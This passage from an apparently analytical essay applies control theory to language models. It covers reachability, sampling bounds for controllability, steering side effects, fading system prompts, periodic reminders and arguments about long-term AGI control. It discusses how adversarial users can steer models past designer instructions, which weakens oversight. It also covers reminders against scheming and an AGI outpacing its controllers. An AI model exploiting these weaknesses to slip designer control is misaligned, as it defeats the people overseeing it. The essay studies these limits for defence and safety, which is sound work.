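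Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, since a better-aligned model takes a longer prompt to misalign. But their formula gives a prompt length that is sufficient for an attack, and doesn't show that shorter prompts fail. Under a cap below that length, an attack is no longer guaranteed to succeed, but it still might. Deriving a lower bound on the attack length from the mixture would require a ceiling L on how much any single token, however strange, can raise the log-odds of the bad component. Prompts of fewer than about log(1/w)/L tokens then couldn't make that component dominant. The quantity β can't serve as L, because it is an average over typical text and an attacker can write atypical text. The well-behaved component would also have to stay well behaved after such prompts, which the theorem doesn't assume. A cap on each message is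 weaker than a cap on the conversation, since many short messages can add up to a long prompt.

Restricting the format can do much more. If users fill in a form with five fields and ten options for each, there are 100,000 possible inputs. At one reply per second, a tester can run all of them in 28 hours and obtain the exact reachable set without any theory of attention, if the software uses greedy decoding and the hardware gives the same result every time. This soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A second form in the same conversation raises it to ten billion, which would take over 300 years at the same rate. Free text is worse, since one free token gives 65,536 cases and two give 4.3 billion.

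Reachability also depends on who can write, how often, and where. Users who can't touch the activations can't reach the states that Mishra and colleagues study, or supply the freely chosen vectors that surjectivity depends on. Someone who has downloaded the weights can do both. Frequency matters because new input can make outputs reachable again after feedback has made them unreachable. Jiang and Haghtalab analyse a robot controller that receives a new observation before each action, and prove that almost any sequence of actions is reachable if an adversary chooses the observations. So an adversary who can insert something at every step is in a stronger position than one who writes a single prompt.

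A certificate from exhaustive testing holds only for the text the tester kept fixed. If the system prompt changes, or a tool returns a web page that was not among the tested inputs, the tester has to start again.

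## Can a designer reliably bring about a chosen behaviour?

Suppose a designer wants a medical chatbot to send everyone who reports chest pain to an emergency service. The designer's instruction has to work whatever the user has already written, and it has to work nearly every time. Reachability guarantees neither, because it requires only that some prompt can produce the output from one starting state. If the model samples its tokens at random, an output can count as reachable even if it appears only once in a billion replies.

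Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, measured how well people can steer a model to an output it is able to produce. They showed people an image that a model had generated and gave them five attempts to make the same model reproduce it. Across ten image models and 554 targets, other people rated the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first in 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Rewriting the first prompt the same number of times without knowing the target achieved more than half of the users' improvement, so much of that improvement came from having several tries. A smaller study with language models gave similar results.

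### Almost certain reachability

Under Soatto and colleagues' first definition, a model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some opening leads the model to that sentence in finitely many steps with probability close to one. They call a sentence meaningful if it can be assembled from pieces of text found on the Internet.

Hardly any long sentence meets this standard word for word. If each token in a twenty-token sentence had a probability of 0.9, the sentence would appear only 12% of the time. Soatto and colleagues therefore want to control meanings, which they define as classes of sentences that a classifier trained on human judgements treats as equivalent. A thousand ways of saying "call an ambulance" can have a total probability near one even if each is rare.

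This definition lets the controller choose the opening, which a designer usually can't do. Their definition for conversations is closer to what a designer needs, because a user who writes every second token must be able to bring the last ℓ tokens to any chosen values from any window. Soatto and colleagues prove one condition that is necessary for this and another that is sufficient:

- **Necessary (surjectivity).** Fix the last ℓ − 2 tokens of the window in any way. Some choice of the earlier tokens must then make the model write any given token next.
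- **Sufficient (bijection).** For even ℓ, fix every token in the window except the one at position C − ℓ + 2, where C is the window's length. As that one token runs through the vocabulary, the model's next token must take every value exactly once. For odd ℓ, the free token is one place earlier.

The necessary condition follows from the state of the window just before the last exchange. The window already ends with the first ℓ − 2 tokens of the target, and the user will type the final one. The model must supply the token in between, and only the text before the target can still be varied to influence it. Under the sufficient condition, each token the user types later determines exactly one of the model's tokens. The proof then uses feedback linearisation, a change of coordinates that makes the conversation behave like a queue the user can fill with any values.

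Real models almost certainly fail the sufficient condition. With ℓ = 10, eight tokens follow the free one. If those eight end in "the capital of France is", the model will write "Paris" for nearly any choice of the free token. Failing the condition does not rule out control, though. The toy model of majority letters fails it for ℓ = 2, because after aa, whatever the third letter is, it writes a. A user who writes every second letter can still bring its last two letters to any values.

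Both theorems concern exact tokens and a model without randomness. To conclude that chatbots are controllable in the space of meanings, Soatto and colleagues must assume that a well-trained model's map from meanings to meanings is effectively a bijection, a postulate they call fragile. In 2023, they judged that the experiments needed to test it were infeasible.

There is reason to doubt that the map between meanings is one-to-one. "Is Paris in France?" and "Is seven a prime number?" both lead to "yes", so the map is one-to-one only if the two questions count as having the same meaning. Soatto and colleagues in effect accept this by postulating that all sentences leading to the same output are equivalent. A bijection between meanings also isn't the single-token condition that the theorem requires. The theorems show what would make a chatbot controllable, but not that any existing chatbot is.

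### How GenCtrl estimates controllability

Cheng and colleagues estimate controllability by sampling. Their method needs no access to the model's weights and makes no assumption about how the model works, only that the score of interest is bounded. It has four steps:

1. Choose a readout and divide its range into N outcome classes. For "toxic" and "not toxic", N is 2. A continuous score is cut into bins of width γ, the error the tester will tolerate.
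2. Choose a distribution of starting states, a distribution of inputs and a number of turns.
3. Draw one starting state, run m conversations from it with independently drawn inputs, and record the final scores. These scores, each widened by γ if the readout is continuous, estimate the reachable set for that start.
4. Repeat this for k starting states and keep the outcomes that appear in all k sets. This intersection estimates the controllable set.

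The number of conversations needed for each start is

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) ).

Here p is the smallest probability at which an outcome counts, and δ is the accepted risk of missing at least one such outcome. If an outcome has probability at least p, one draw misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent draws all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. Since there are at most N such outcomes, the risk of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the second term of the bound.

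For two outcome classes, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, the formula gives log(0.025)/log(0.99), or 368 conversations. If p is one in a million, the tester needs about 3.7 million. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra conversations, because m grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but rarer outcomes require many more, because m grows almost in proportion to 1/p.

Cheng and colleagues checked the bound on a model with 4 billion parameters, using 10,000 scored replies as a stand-in for the true distribution. The formula required 104 samples, but about 40 were enough. Their worked example on toxicity mistakenly gives 2,204 samples for eight bins, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, whereas the formula gives 5,073. Using a base-10 logarithm in the numerator produces the smaller number. With 2,204 samples, the guaranteed confidence is about 12% instead of 95%.

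The second bound gives the number of starting states:

k ≥ log(ε · δ_C) / log(1 − α).

An outcome counts as controllable if at least a share 1 − α of starting states can reach it. ε is the tolerated amount of wrongly included outcomes, and δ_C is the accepted risk of exceeding that amount. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ_C = 0.05, the formula gives log(0.0025)/log(0.9), which rounds up to 57 sampled starting states. If fewer than 90% of starting states can reach an outcome, the probability that all 57 sampled states can reach it is at most 0.9^57, or about 0.0025.

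The two error rates combine to give an overall confidence of (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k, where δ_R is the δ used for each reachable set. With δ_R = 0.05 and k = 57 starts, the overall confidence is only about 5%, so each reachable set needs a far smaller δ_R. For two outcome classes, p = 0.01 and an overall confidence of 95%, splitting the error evenly requires 64 starts with about 850 conversations each, or about 54,000 in total. With p at one in a million, the total exceeds 540 million. The toolkit can search for the split that needs the fewest conversations, but a small p still requires a large number of them.

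In a footnote, Cheng and colleagues claim that the estimated set never leaves out a controllable outcome. This seems wrong. An outcome that exactly 90% of starts can reach counts as controllable, but it remains after 57 intersections only about 0.25% of the time. Even an outcome that 99% of starts can reach drops out in 44% of tests. A designer can put some trust in an outcome that stays in the set, but a missing outcome may still be reachable from nearly every start.

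### What "unreachable" means in a sampled test

If a tester runs 368 conversations from one starting point and sees no harmful reply, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs drawn from the chosen distribution lead to harm from that starting point. Even if the bound were one in a million, a service that handles ten million such conversations a day could still produce up to ten harmful replies daily.

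The choice of distribution matters even more than the size of p. Ordinary requests almost never contain nonsense prompts like those from the Wikitext experiments, so no feasible number of samples would include a particular one, but an adversary can type it. Under this method, "unreachable" therefore means "rare among the sampled inputs", which is weak evidence about what a hostile user could do.

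A tester could instead draw the inputs from an attack generator, and Cheng and colleagues list reachable sets under adversarial inputs among the possible uses of their work. The guarantee would then cover only that generator. It also requires independent draws, whereas a competent attacker uses each failure to choose the next attempt. The tester could count a complete adaptive search as a single draw, but each draw would then take thousands of model calls.

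### Asking for a given formality

In their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for a story with a formality between 0 and 1. The conversations began with unrelated opening lines, and a neural classifier scored each reply. When a reply missed the target, the model received an automatic message with the requested level, the level it had produced, and whether it had been too formal or too informal. The tolerance γ and the parameter α were both 0.1.

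Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all three tended to produce formal text. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. Cheng and colleagues had checked by hand that some input produces the extreme values, so a lack of reachability doesn't explain the failures.

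The models also overshot, even though the feedback contained the exact error. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was aiming for 96.31% and scored 99.72%. Over the next four turns it swapped "at once" for "immediately" and "without delay", and the score never fell below 99.6%. This still counts as a success because it is within the tolerance of 0.1. In another conversation, the model was aiming for 25.65%, scored 12.27% at first, and came within half a percentage point on the second attempt.

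The controller may be part of the problem. The automatic message repeated the original request every time, whereas a person who kept getting 99% might try asking for 85%. The experiment shows what this feedback can achieve, and a better controller could do more.

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the share of the range that was controllable rose with size. But the 14-billion-parameter model, given no examples, still had a mean error near 0.25, where choosing each story's formality at random would have given 0.33. These models are small by 2026 standards. The trend suggests that frontier models would do better, but nobody seems to have published the same test on them.

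Good results on one task didn't carry over to others. Gemma3-4B did well on formality but wasn't fully controllable when asked for an even or odd number. On the same number task, SmolLM3-3B produced the right kind of number almost every time on average, but it failed the controllability test because it couldn't be controlled from some starting states. A designer who looks only at the average would miss this kind of failure, which matters when other people start the conversations.

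### Calibration and side effects

A model can be controllable without doing what it is asked. Calibration is the degree to which the output matches the request. When Cheng and colleagues asked image models for a given colour saturation, two of the models covered the entire range, but the correlation between requested and produced saturation was below 0.1. The number in the prompt was therefore almost useless for choosing a saturation level. A designer could still build a table of which request gives which result, but only if the results are repeatable and the table holds from every starting state.

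Steering one property can also change others. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked models to rewrite texts and measured four properties on scales from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. They call the distance between the requested and actual results the steering error, and divide it into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a share of the requested change. The side-effect score is the movement at right angles to that direction, as a share of all movement.

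For example, suppose a text has a formality of 0.4 and a difficulty of 0.4, and the user wants a formality of 0.7 with the same difficulty. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. Formality rose by 0.2, which is 0.1 less than the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. Difficulty also rose by 0.2, although the user wanted it unchanged. The text moved a straight-line distance of 0.28 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71.

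The best model in Chang and colleagues' main comparison, Llama-3.3-70B, had a median side-effect score of 0.718, which means it typically changed properties the user hadn't asked to change about as much as it made the requested change. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random results. Some miscalibration is unavoidable when the request is "slightly more formal", since the model has to guess how much that is. The side effects are harder to excuse, because the user hadn't asked for those properties to change.

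More careful prompts, including ones that told the model to change nothing else, didn't help much. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one helped much more, so the models could produce good rewrites but didn't do so reliably on a single request. In a simpler test with two properties, fine-tuning a smaller model to reduce the steering error worked about as well as picking the best of 128 attempts, though side effects remained.

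Changing one behaviour can make a model less safe if it also changes others that the designer doesn't measure. For example, an instruction that lowers a model's toxicity score may also make the model more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. A designer who measured only toxicity would conclude that the instruction had worked completely.

### Controlling a distribution

When a model samples its tokens at random, the same input can produce different replies. Cheng and colleagues repeated their language tests with random sampling and found the same broad pattern, though the outputs were more scattered and matched the request less closely. In this setting, an outcome is in the controllable set if it can occur from most starts, even if the right input doesn't produce it every time.

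A designer can instead try to control the average score. Cheng and colleagues give a sampling bound for this too, but estimating the average for each input requires many replies. By the inequality they use, estimating the mean of a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,950 replies to a single prompt.

A designer often needs to control the upper tail of a score's distribution rather than its mean. For example, two system prompts could both give a mean toxicity of 0.02, but with one, every reply scores a harmless 0.02, while with the other, 2% of replies score 1 and the rest score 0. Controlling the tail requires very large samples because the outcomes that matter are rare.

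Controlling the full shape of a distribution is harder still, as Wang and colleagues found even for a single next token. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem. If a chatbot should recommend each of two equally good products half the time, software can pick one at random and tell the model to recommend it, so the model only has to follow a definite instruction.

### One success against all cases

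A designer who writes a system prompt needs a single text that works for every conversation and every later message, whereas an adversary needs to succeed only once. The designer's task is harder still because they must choose the text before seeing what the user writes. A controller that responds to each message has an easier task because it can use a different correction each time.

If 1% of the inputs in some distribution lead to harm, 368 conversations drawn from it give a tester a 97.5% chance of seeing that harm, and give an attacker the same chance of causing it. A designer's instruction that works 99% of the time is therefore not reliable enough to stop an adversary who can keep trying.

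The asymmetry also affects how to combine results from different starting states. Intersecting the reachable sets, as Cheng and colleagues do, shows what a designer can rely on, but a tester who wants to know what an attacker can achieve should take their union. An intersection of 57 sets will almost certainly exclude a harmful output that is reachable from only one start in a hundred, whereas the union will include it if the tester samples any such start.

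If larger models follow requests from more starting states, a designer's instructions will hold in more conversations, but a malicious user's may too. A designer wants a model that is highly controllable through the system prompt and much less so through user messages and web pages. A single controllability score can't show whether a model has this combination, so a tester would have to measure the designer's control while users are hostile and, separately, the users' control while the system prompt is in place.

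A designer can make a model easier to steer without helping an adversary by restricting what the model can produce. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model with only one possible output is perfectly steerable. They found that restricting image models to a single random seed made them easier to steer but reduced the range of images they could produce. A chatbot limited to fifty approved answers is easier to direct and harder to abuse, but it can't help users whose questions those answers don't cover.

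## How long can a finite instruction govern a generation that keeps running?

A designer writes a system prompt once, but the model may then generate text for days. In the sliding-window description, the model's context holds only the last C tokens, so a prompt that nobody repeats has left it after C + 1 steps. Soatto and colleagues describe the model after that point as a random walk that can eventually reach every state.

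Standard sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can get from any window to any other by writing the right C tokens. Generation is a Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on the present one), and a theorem about chains like this implies that each window's probability converges to the same long-run value whatever the opening prompt was. So if the run never stops, the instruction eventually makes no difference. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, and it could take longer than anyone will ever run a model. The theorem also doesn't apply to greedy decoding, and it may not apply to the common sampling methods that set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. In those cases, a model can stay forever in whatever pattern the prompt started.

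Software can also keep the system prompt at the front of the window and drop older conversation. The prompt then always remains, but the output depends on more and more other text as the conversation grows. A 500-token prompt is half of a 1,000-token conversation and 0.25% of a full 200,000-token window.

An instruction's share of the text may be a poor measure of its influence. If 100 tokens in a text of 100,000 are instruction tokens, and each has an attention score 5 points higher than the other tokens, exponentiation gives each one 148 times as much weight. Together they receive about 13% of the attention, although they make up only 0.1% of the text. Because attention scores are bounded, the instruction's share of attention would still approach zero as the text grows, but the text may fill the context window long before then.

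### Effects that outlast the instruction

The toy model, which writes the majority letter in its three-letter window, keeps writing b after the controller's two b's have left the window, because the window then contains only b's that the model wrote. A chatbot told to answer in French may similarly continue in French after the instruction has left its context window, because thirty earlier replies in French make another one more likely.

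A more realistic version of the toy model writes the minority letter with a small probability ε at each step. While it is writing b's, the pattern breaks only if a stray a is followed by a second one within the next two steps. The first stray has probability ε per step, and the probability that a second follows in time is about 2ε. The pattern therefore breaks with probability of about 2ε² per step and lasts about 1/(2ε²) steps. For ε = 0.01 that is 5,000 steps, over 1,600 times as long as the controller's letters stayed in the window.

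A longer window makes the pattern last much longer. If the model follows the majority of its last five letters, the pattern breaks only when three strays fall within five steps, which happens with probability about 6ε³ per step. The pattern then lasts about 167,000 steps. With seven letters, it lasts about five million.

After a break, the model writes a's just as persistently. In the three-letter version, the chance that it is in the b pattern is about 57% after 5,000 steps and 50.002% after 25,000, by which point the original instruction is practically useless for predicting what it writes. The next section discusses measuring whether real models have patterns that sustain themselves like this.

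### Systems that amplify errors

Some systems magnify small errors. One example is x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), where a controller chooses the input u to keep x near zero. Suppose a designer measures the starting value of x with an error of 0.001 and fixes all the inputs in advance to cancel the measured value. The error remains, doubles at every step, and exceeds 1 after ten steps. To delay this by ten more steps, the designer would need a measurement about a thousand times as precise.

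If the start lies somewhere between 0 and 1, B bits locate it to within 2^−B. After B steps the uncertainty is back to 1, so each bit about the start makes the instruction work for one more step. An instruction with a thousand such bits works for a thousand steps. In the noisy toy model, two letters worked for thousands of steps because that system removes most errors by itself.

A controller can control the doubling system indefinitely if it keeps receiving enough information, and the data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate. In a linear system with several variables, errors grow or shrink by a fixed factor in each of several directions (the factors are the absolute values of the system's eigenvalues). The minimum rate, in bits per step, is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of all factors above one. For factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the minimum is 1 + 0.585, or about 1.6 bits per step, because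 errors in the third direction shrink without control. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits general versions of the theorem to Tatikonda and Mitter, among others, and versions for noisy systems to Nair and Evans, among others.

*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) solves the case in which the system has a single variable with growth factor *a* and the controller receives one symbol per step from a fixed alphabet. The smallest alphabet that can stabilize the system has ⌊*a*⌋ + 1 symbols, where ⌊*a*⌋ is *a* rounded down. For *a* = 1.5, two symbols are enough, and they can mean "positive" and "negative".

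Suppose the controller has a bound C on the distance of x from zero. If it receives the sign of x, it can push x back by aC/2, and the next value is then at most aC/2 plus the noise away from zero. With a = 1.5 and noise of at most 1, this bound settles at 4. With a = 2, the sign halves the uncertainty and the dynamics double it again, so the noise adds up without limit, and the controller needs a third symbol. If the noise is occasionally huge, the sensor also has to use some of its symbols to report whether x is still within the expected range. When it isn't, the controller searches ever larger ranges until it finds x.

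The data-rate theorem applies to text only by analogy. A string of tokens has no eigenvalues, and there is no accepted measure of how fast an error in a text grows. Uncertainty about the state also can't grow without limit in a finite window. According to *Invariance Properties*, keeping the state near a point, keeping it inside a set, and stabilising it from every start are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems, while similar methods handle all three for linear systems. So there may be no single number of bits per token that keeps a language model on task.

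The analogy suggests measuring whether a running model produces harmful deviations faster than corrections arrive. A system prompt supplied only once delivers all its information at the start. If the model amplifies errors, such a prompt can work for only a limited time, however well written it is.

### How small risks add up

Suppose each step of a run carries some risk of an irreversible failure, such as deleting a customer's only database. Let p(t) be the risk at step t, given that nothing has gone wrong before. The chance of getting through n steps is then

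(1 − p(1)) · (1 − p(2)) · … · (1 − p(n)).

This doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each risk already takes the earlier success into account.

With a constant failure risk of one in a million per step, the chance of no failure is 37% over a million steps and 0.005% over ten million. A 99% chance of getting through a million steps requires a risk of one in a hundred million per step.

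Over an endless run, the chance of survival stays above zero only if the risks at each step have a finite sum and none of them equals one. Risks that shrink towards zero can still make failure certain. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero, whereas with risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never drops below 50%. Nothing obvious would make a model with fixed weights and a sliding window become safer that quickly. It has finitely many possible windows, so if each carries some risk, the risk at every step is at least as large as the smallest of these, and an endless run is certain to fail.

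A designer can avoid endless runs by stopping the model after an hour, for example, and starting the next task with an empty context. This reduces the total risk only if the risk per step rises with the length of the run. If the risk per step is constant, a thousand runs of a thousand steps carry the same total risk as one run of a million steps.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used the same arithmetic against autoregressive models, which generate text token by token. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, his slides gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n if errors are independent, where e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The slides added that this "diverges exponentially". *Toward a Control Theory of LLMs* cites a similar remark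 by LeCun as one reason for anyone who wants to build on language models to worry.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates from the formula that half of all answers contain an error after about 70 tokens if e is 1%, and after about 700 if e is 0.1%.

The word "diverges" is misleading here. In LeCun's formula, the risk of error is the same for every token, so the chance of having avoided every error shrinks as the output gets longer. The errors themselves don't grow, unlike in the doubling system, where a small error becomes a large one. A model could fit the formula perfectly while making only small, unrelated errors.

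Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model can't recover from them. Independence gets the most attention. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether the process might correct itself. But even without independence, the chance of a flawless answer falls at least exponentially with length if the risk of a first error at each position never drops below some fixed value above zero.

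Dependence does matter for measuring e. A model commenting on a chess game may write that a queen was captured when it wasn't, and then base ten more false statements on this. Counting errors in long texts would give eleven, although e should include only the risk of the first. The measured rate would be too high, and the formula would predict failure too early.

Recovery makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a model on the right track goes wrong with probability 1% per step, and a model on the wrong track notices and repairs the error with probability 20% per step. After 1,000 steps, the chance that the model has never gone wrong is 0.004%, but the chance that it is then on the right track is about 95%, and remains about 95% however long the run continues. The post reports no data, but Miranda proposes testing whether the chance that a real system is on the right track falls toward zero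 or levels off, particularly in systems where a program such as the proof checker Lean rejects wrong steps so that the model can try again.

One version of the argument relies on probabilities instead of errors. In this version, a text becomes less likely under the distribution of human writing as it gets longer, so the model ends up far from its training data. A comment on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replies that a text can be far from the training distribution in this sense and still be coherent and true. That seems right. If a model writes "whilst" a little more often than people do, the probability of its text under human writing, divided by its probability under the model, will typically shrink exponentially with length, but this does readers no harm.

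LeCun's formula therefore models irreversible failures well, but it is a poor fit for answers that the system can check and revise. If a later line in a chain of thought corrects a wrong one, the error only wastes some tokens. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, it may be unable to recover the money, whatever it writes next.

### Measurements of fading instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long chatbots follow a system prompt. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". To measure obedience in a given round, they went back to that round, replaced the other bot's message with a test question, and scored the answer between 0 and 1 with a short program. For example, a language detector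 could score the probability that the answer was in French. The benchmark contained 100 system prompts covering topics such as output format, character and language.

On average over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its instruction within the eight rounds. Li and colleagues found drift in GPT-3.5 too. The LLaMA bot also began to adopt the other bot's instruction, which it could only pick up from the replies. This suggests a user could change a chatbot's behaviour just by behaving differently for long enough. The bot's own system prompt stayed in its input throughout, so the sliding window doesn't explain the result.

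Li and colleagues suspected that attention was the cause. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they measured the share of attention that went to the system prompt and reported results for one attention head over twelve conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply between replies. If attention were spread evenly over all the text, the share would have fallen smoothly with every token. They offer an explanation for an idealised model, in which the vectors of tokens the model writes stay within a narrow cone of directions, while text from a user widens the cone.

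They rightly call the link between fading attention and fading obedience a hypothesis, since they showed only that the two occur together, and in models of different sizes. Their remedy, split-softmax, increases attention to the system prompt during generation, and it gave a better trade-off between obedience and general performance than two other methods. That result is weak evidence about the cause, because more attention to an instruction might strengthen it whatever had weakened it. The experiment shows that an instruction can fade while it is still in the window, but it ran for eight rounds on models that are now several generations old, so it doesn't show how long a 2026 model will follow one.

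Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, made a more recent attempt to measure degradation. Their Fatigue Index combines three quantities at each token:

- how little attention the last layer pays to the prompt (weight 0.40);
- how far the uncertainty about the next token lies outside a "healthy" range (0.35);
- how far the internal activations have moved from where they were at the end of the prompt (0.25).

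The experiments covered nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, though most used only OPT-2.7B. The index rose steeply in the first five tokens and more slowly afterwards. It detected repetitive text well, with an AUROC of 0.976 on one set of questions. An AUROC of 1 means that the index ranks every highly repetitive text above every other text, and 0.5 is chance.

The paper says in its introduction that models lose track of their instructions over long generations, but its experiments don't test this. No text was longer than 120 tokens, and Marwah and colleagues state that the index covers departures from instructions only when they show up as repetition. The steep rise at the start is partly due to how distance is measured, because the distance from the end of the prompt starts at zero and can only increase.

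Attention to the prompt has the largest weight, but by itself it scored 0.31, which is worse than chance. In these experiments, then, low attention to the prompt went with less repetition. Marwah and colleagues keep the large weight because they think attention reflects instruction following, which they didn't measure. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.94 between the index and repetition, while the main results for the three question sets lie between 0.82 and 0.86. The study supports little more than a detector of repetition in short texts from small models.

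### Repeating the instruction

An obvious remedy is to repeat the instruction at intervals. Rivasseau (2025) argues for this in *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models*. A system prompt of s tokens makes up s/l of a text of l tokens, so its share approaches zero as the text grows. If the operator adds a reminder of r tokens for every t tokens of text, the system prompt and reminders together never make up less than r/t of the text. With 50 tokens in every 1,000, for example, their share stays at 5% or more. Rivasseau concludes that the operator can make this share as large as desired and so obtain "arbitrarily strong security guarantees". He also suggests adding reminders to a model's chain of thought to prevent scheming.

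The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns only the number of tokens. To draw a conclusion about security from it, Rivasseau assumes that the model attends to the reminders in proportion to their length and that attention produces obedience. Li and colleagues' measurements contradict strict proportionality. An adversary can also write a message telling the model to disregard the reminders, and Rivasseau does not show that this would fail.

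Rivasseau reports no experiments and draws evidence from reminders that Anthropic added to long conversations with its Claude models in September and October 2025. Some users complained that the reminders kept pulling the chatbot back to its standard personality, which Rivasseau takes as confirmation that reminders work. The complaints suggest that reminders can change a model's behaviour mid-conversation. But they come from people who noticed an effect and disliked it, and they don't show how often the reminders failed or whether they would stop a determined attacker. Rivasseau acknowledges that reminders take up space and may distract the model from its task.

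Reminders on a fixed schedule can keep a model's average behaviour good indefinitely, but the risk of at least one failure keeps growing, even if every reminder works. Suppose that in the noisy toy model, with ε = 0.01, the controller inserts two b's every 100 steps, which always restores the b pattern. The pattern breaks in about 2% of these intervals, halfway through on average, so the model spends only about 1% of its time in the wrong pattern, however long it runs. Without reminders, it would eventually spend half its time there. But the chance that the pattern has never broken falls to about 37% after 5,000 steps. A controller that watches the output could insert the two b's as soon as they are needed. A later section covers this kind of feedback.

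### Questions that no algorithm can answer

With a finite window and greedy decoding, a computer could in principle answer any question about an unlimited run. It could run the model until a window repeats and check whether the harmful output had appeared by then. In practice this is hopeless, since a window of 1,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 65,536 has about 10^4,816 possible contents.

The situation changes if the system has unlimited memory. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) let the model add its output to the end of a text of unlimited length, while its window moves along the text from the front. The text works as a queue, so the model reads what it wrote much earlier. They proved that 2,027 simple rules for reading and adding symbols are enough to imitate any computer program. They also wrote a single system prompt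 that led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply every rule correctly under greedy decoding.

In this set-up, a finite instruction can govern a computation of any length because the instruction stays in the model's context at every step and greedy decoding adds no noise. If the model misapplied a rule once in a million steps on average, the chance that the computation was still correct after a million steps would be about 37%.

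Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Since the extended system can simulate any program, no algorithm can decide, for every starting text, whether the system will ever write a given token. A user can create a similar situation by giving an ordinary model a file that it can read and extend without limit.

Undecidability rules out only a single method that works for every starting text and an unlimited run. A proof about one particular system may still be possible, and a designer can choose a system that allows one. For example, if the software blocks a token, the system will never output it, whatever the model computes. A time limit also removes the problem, because a tester can find out what a deterministic system does with a given text in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. Testing may still take far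 too long, but that is also true of ordinary models with a finite window.

### Claims that lasting control is impossible

Some writers go further and argue that no method could keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long run. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* describes a research programme that aims to prove this. It would first establish limits on what any controller can do, then show that an AGI's interactions with its surroundings converge on dangerous conditions outside those limits, and finally derive a contradiction with long-term safety. "Long-term" means for ever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. "Safety" means that conditions on Earth stay within the range humans need to survive.

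The programme's question is legitimate, but Ellen states these results as aims and doesn't prove them. The results also depend heavily on the definitions. Ellen defines general AI as a system that can modify itself in ways nobody can remove, and infers that it is undecidable whether the system's builders have fully defined its goals. A critic can accept the definition and ask whether anyone has to build such a system. Even for such a system, undecidability would mean only that no general method settles the question, and a system whose builders didn't define every goal could still be safe.

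Any constant risk of failure, however small, makes failure certain if a system runs for ever. This is as true of dams and governments as of AI. Over a thousand years, though, the size of the risk matters. A yearly risk of one in a million gives a 99.9% chance of no failure, while one in a thousand gives a 37% chance. To be useful for decisions, an impossibility claim would need a lower bound on the yearly risk that holds for every possible design.

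Ellen also says that controlling an AGI in practice requires detecting, modelling and simulating its internal effects and then correcting their consequences outside. Control does not always require so much information, though the case for impossibility would be strong if a controller had to follow everything inside a system far more complex than itself. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without a model of the weather, because it only has to measure whether the temperature is too low. Similarly, under the data-rate theorem, a controller needs no information about directions in which errors die out by themselves. Supporters of the impossibility claim would have to show that an AGI produces dangerous deviations faster than any controller could detect and respond to them, and that no designer could build an AGI that corrects more of them itself.

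## Does a running model settle, cycle or drift?

Whether a running model is stable depends on what counts as staying close to a pattern after a disturbance. For room temperature, closeness can be measured in degrees, but text has no agreed measure of distance. Adding one word can reverse an instruction, and two instructions with the same meaning can have no words in common, such as "Sell the shares" and "Please dispose of my holdings".

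The textbook definition of stability becomes empty if we measure distance by counting changed tokens. It requires that, for every tolerance, the system stays within that tolerance after any sufficiently small disturbance, and we can choose how small. The smallest possible change to a text is one token, so we can set the limit at half a token. Only the undisturbed text then qualifies, and every pattern under greedy decoding counts as stable. A useful claim of stability has to specify the disturbances, the distance measure and the length of time.

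Nosrati and colleagues treat stability as a property of a model's internal dynamics that keeps its outputs bounded. This matters for designs like Mamba, whose hidden vector could in principle grow without limit. But a model that picks every token from a fixed list has bounded outputs even when it writes threats, so bounding them does little for safety.

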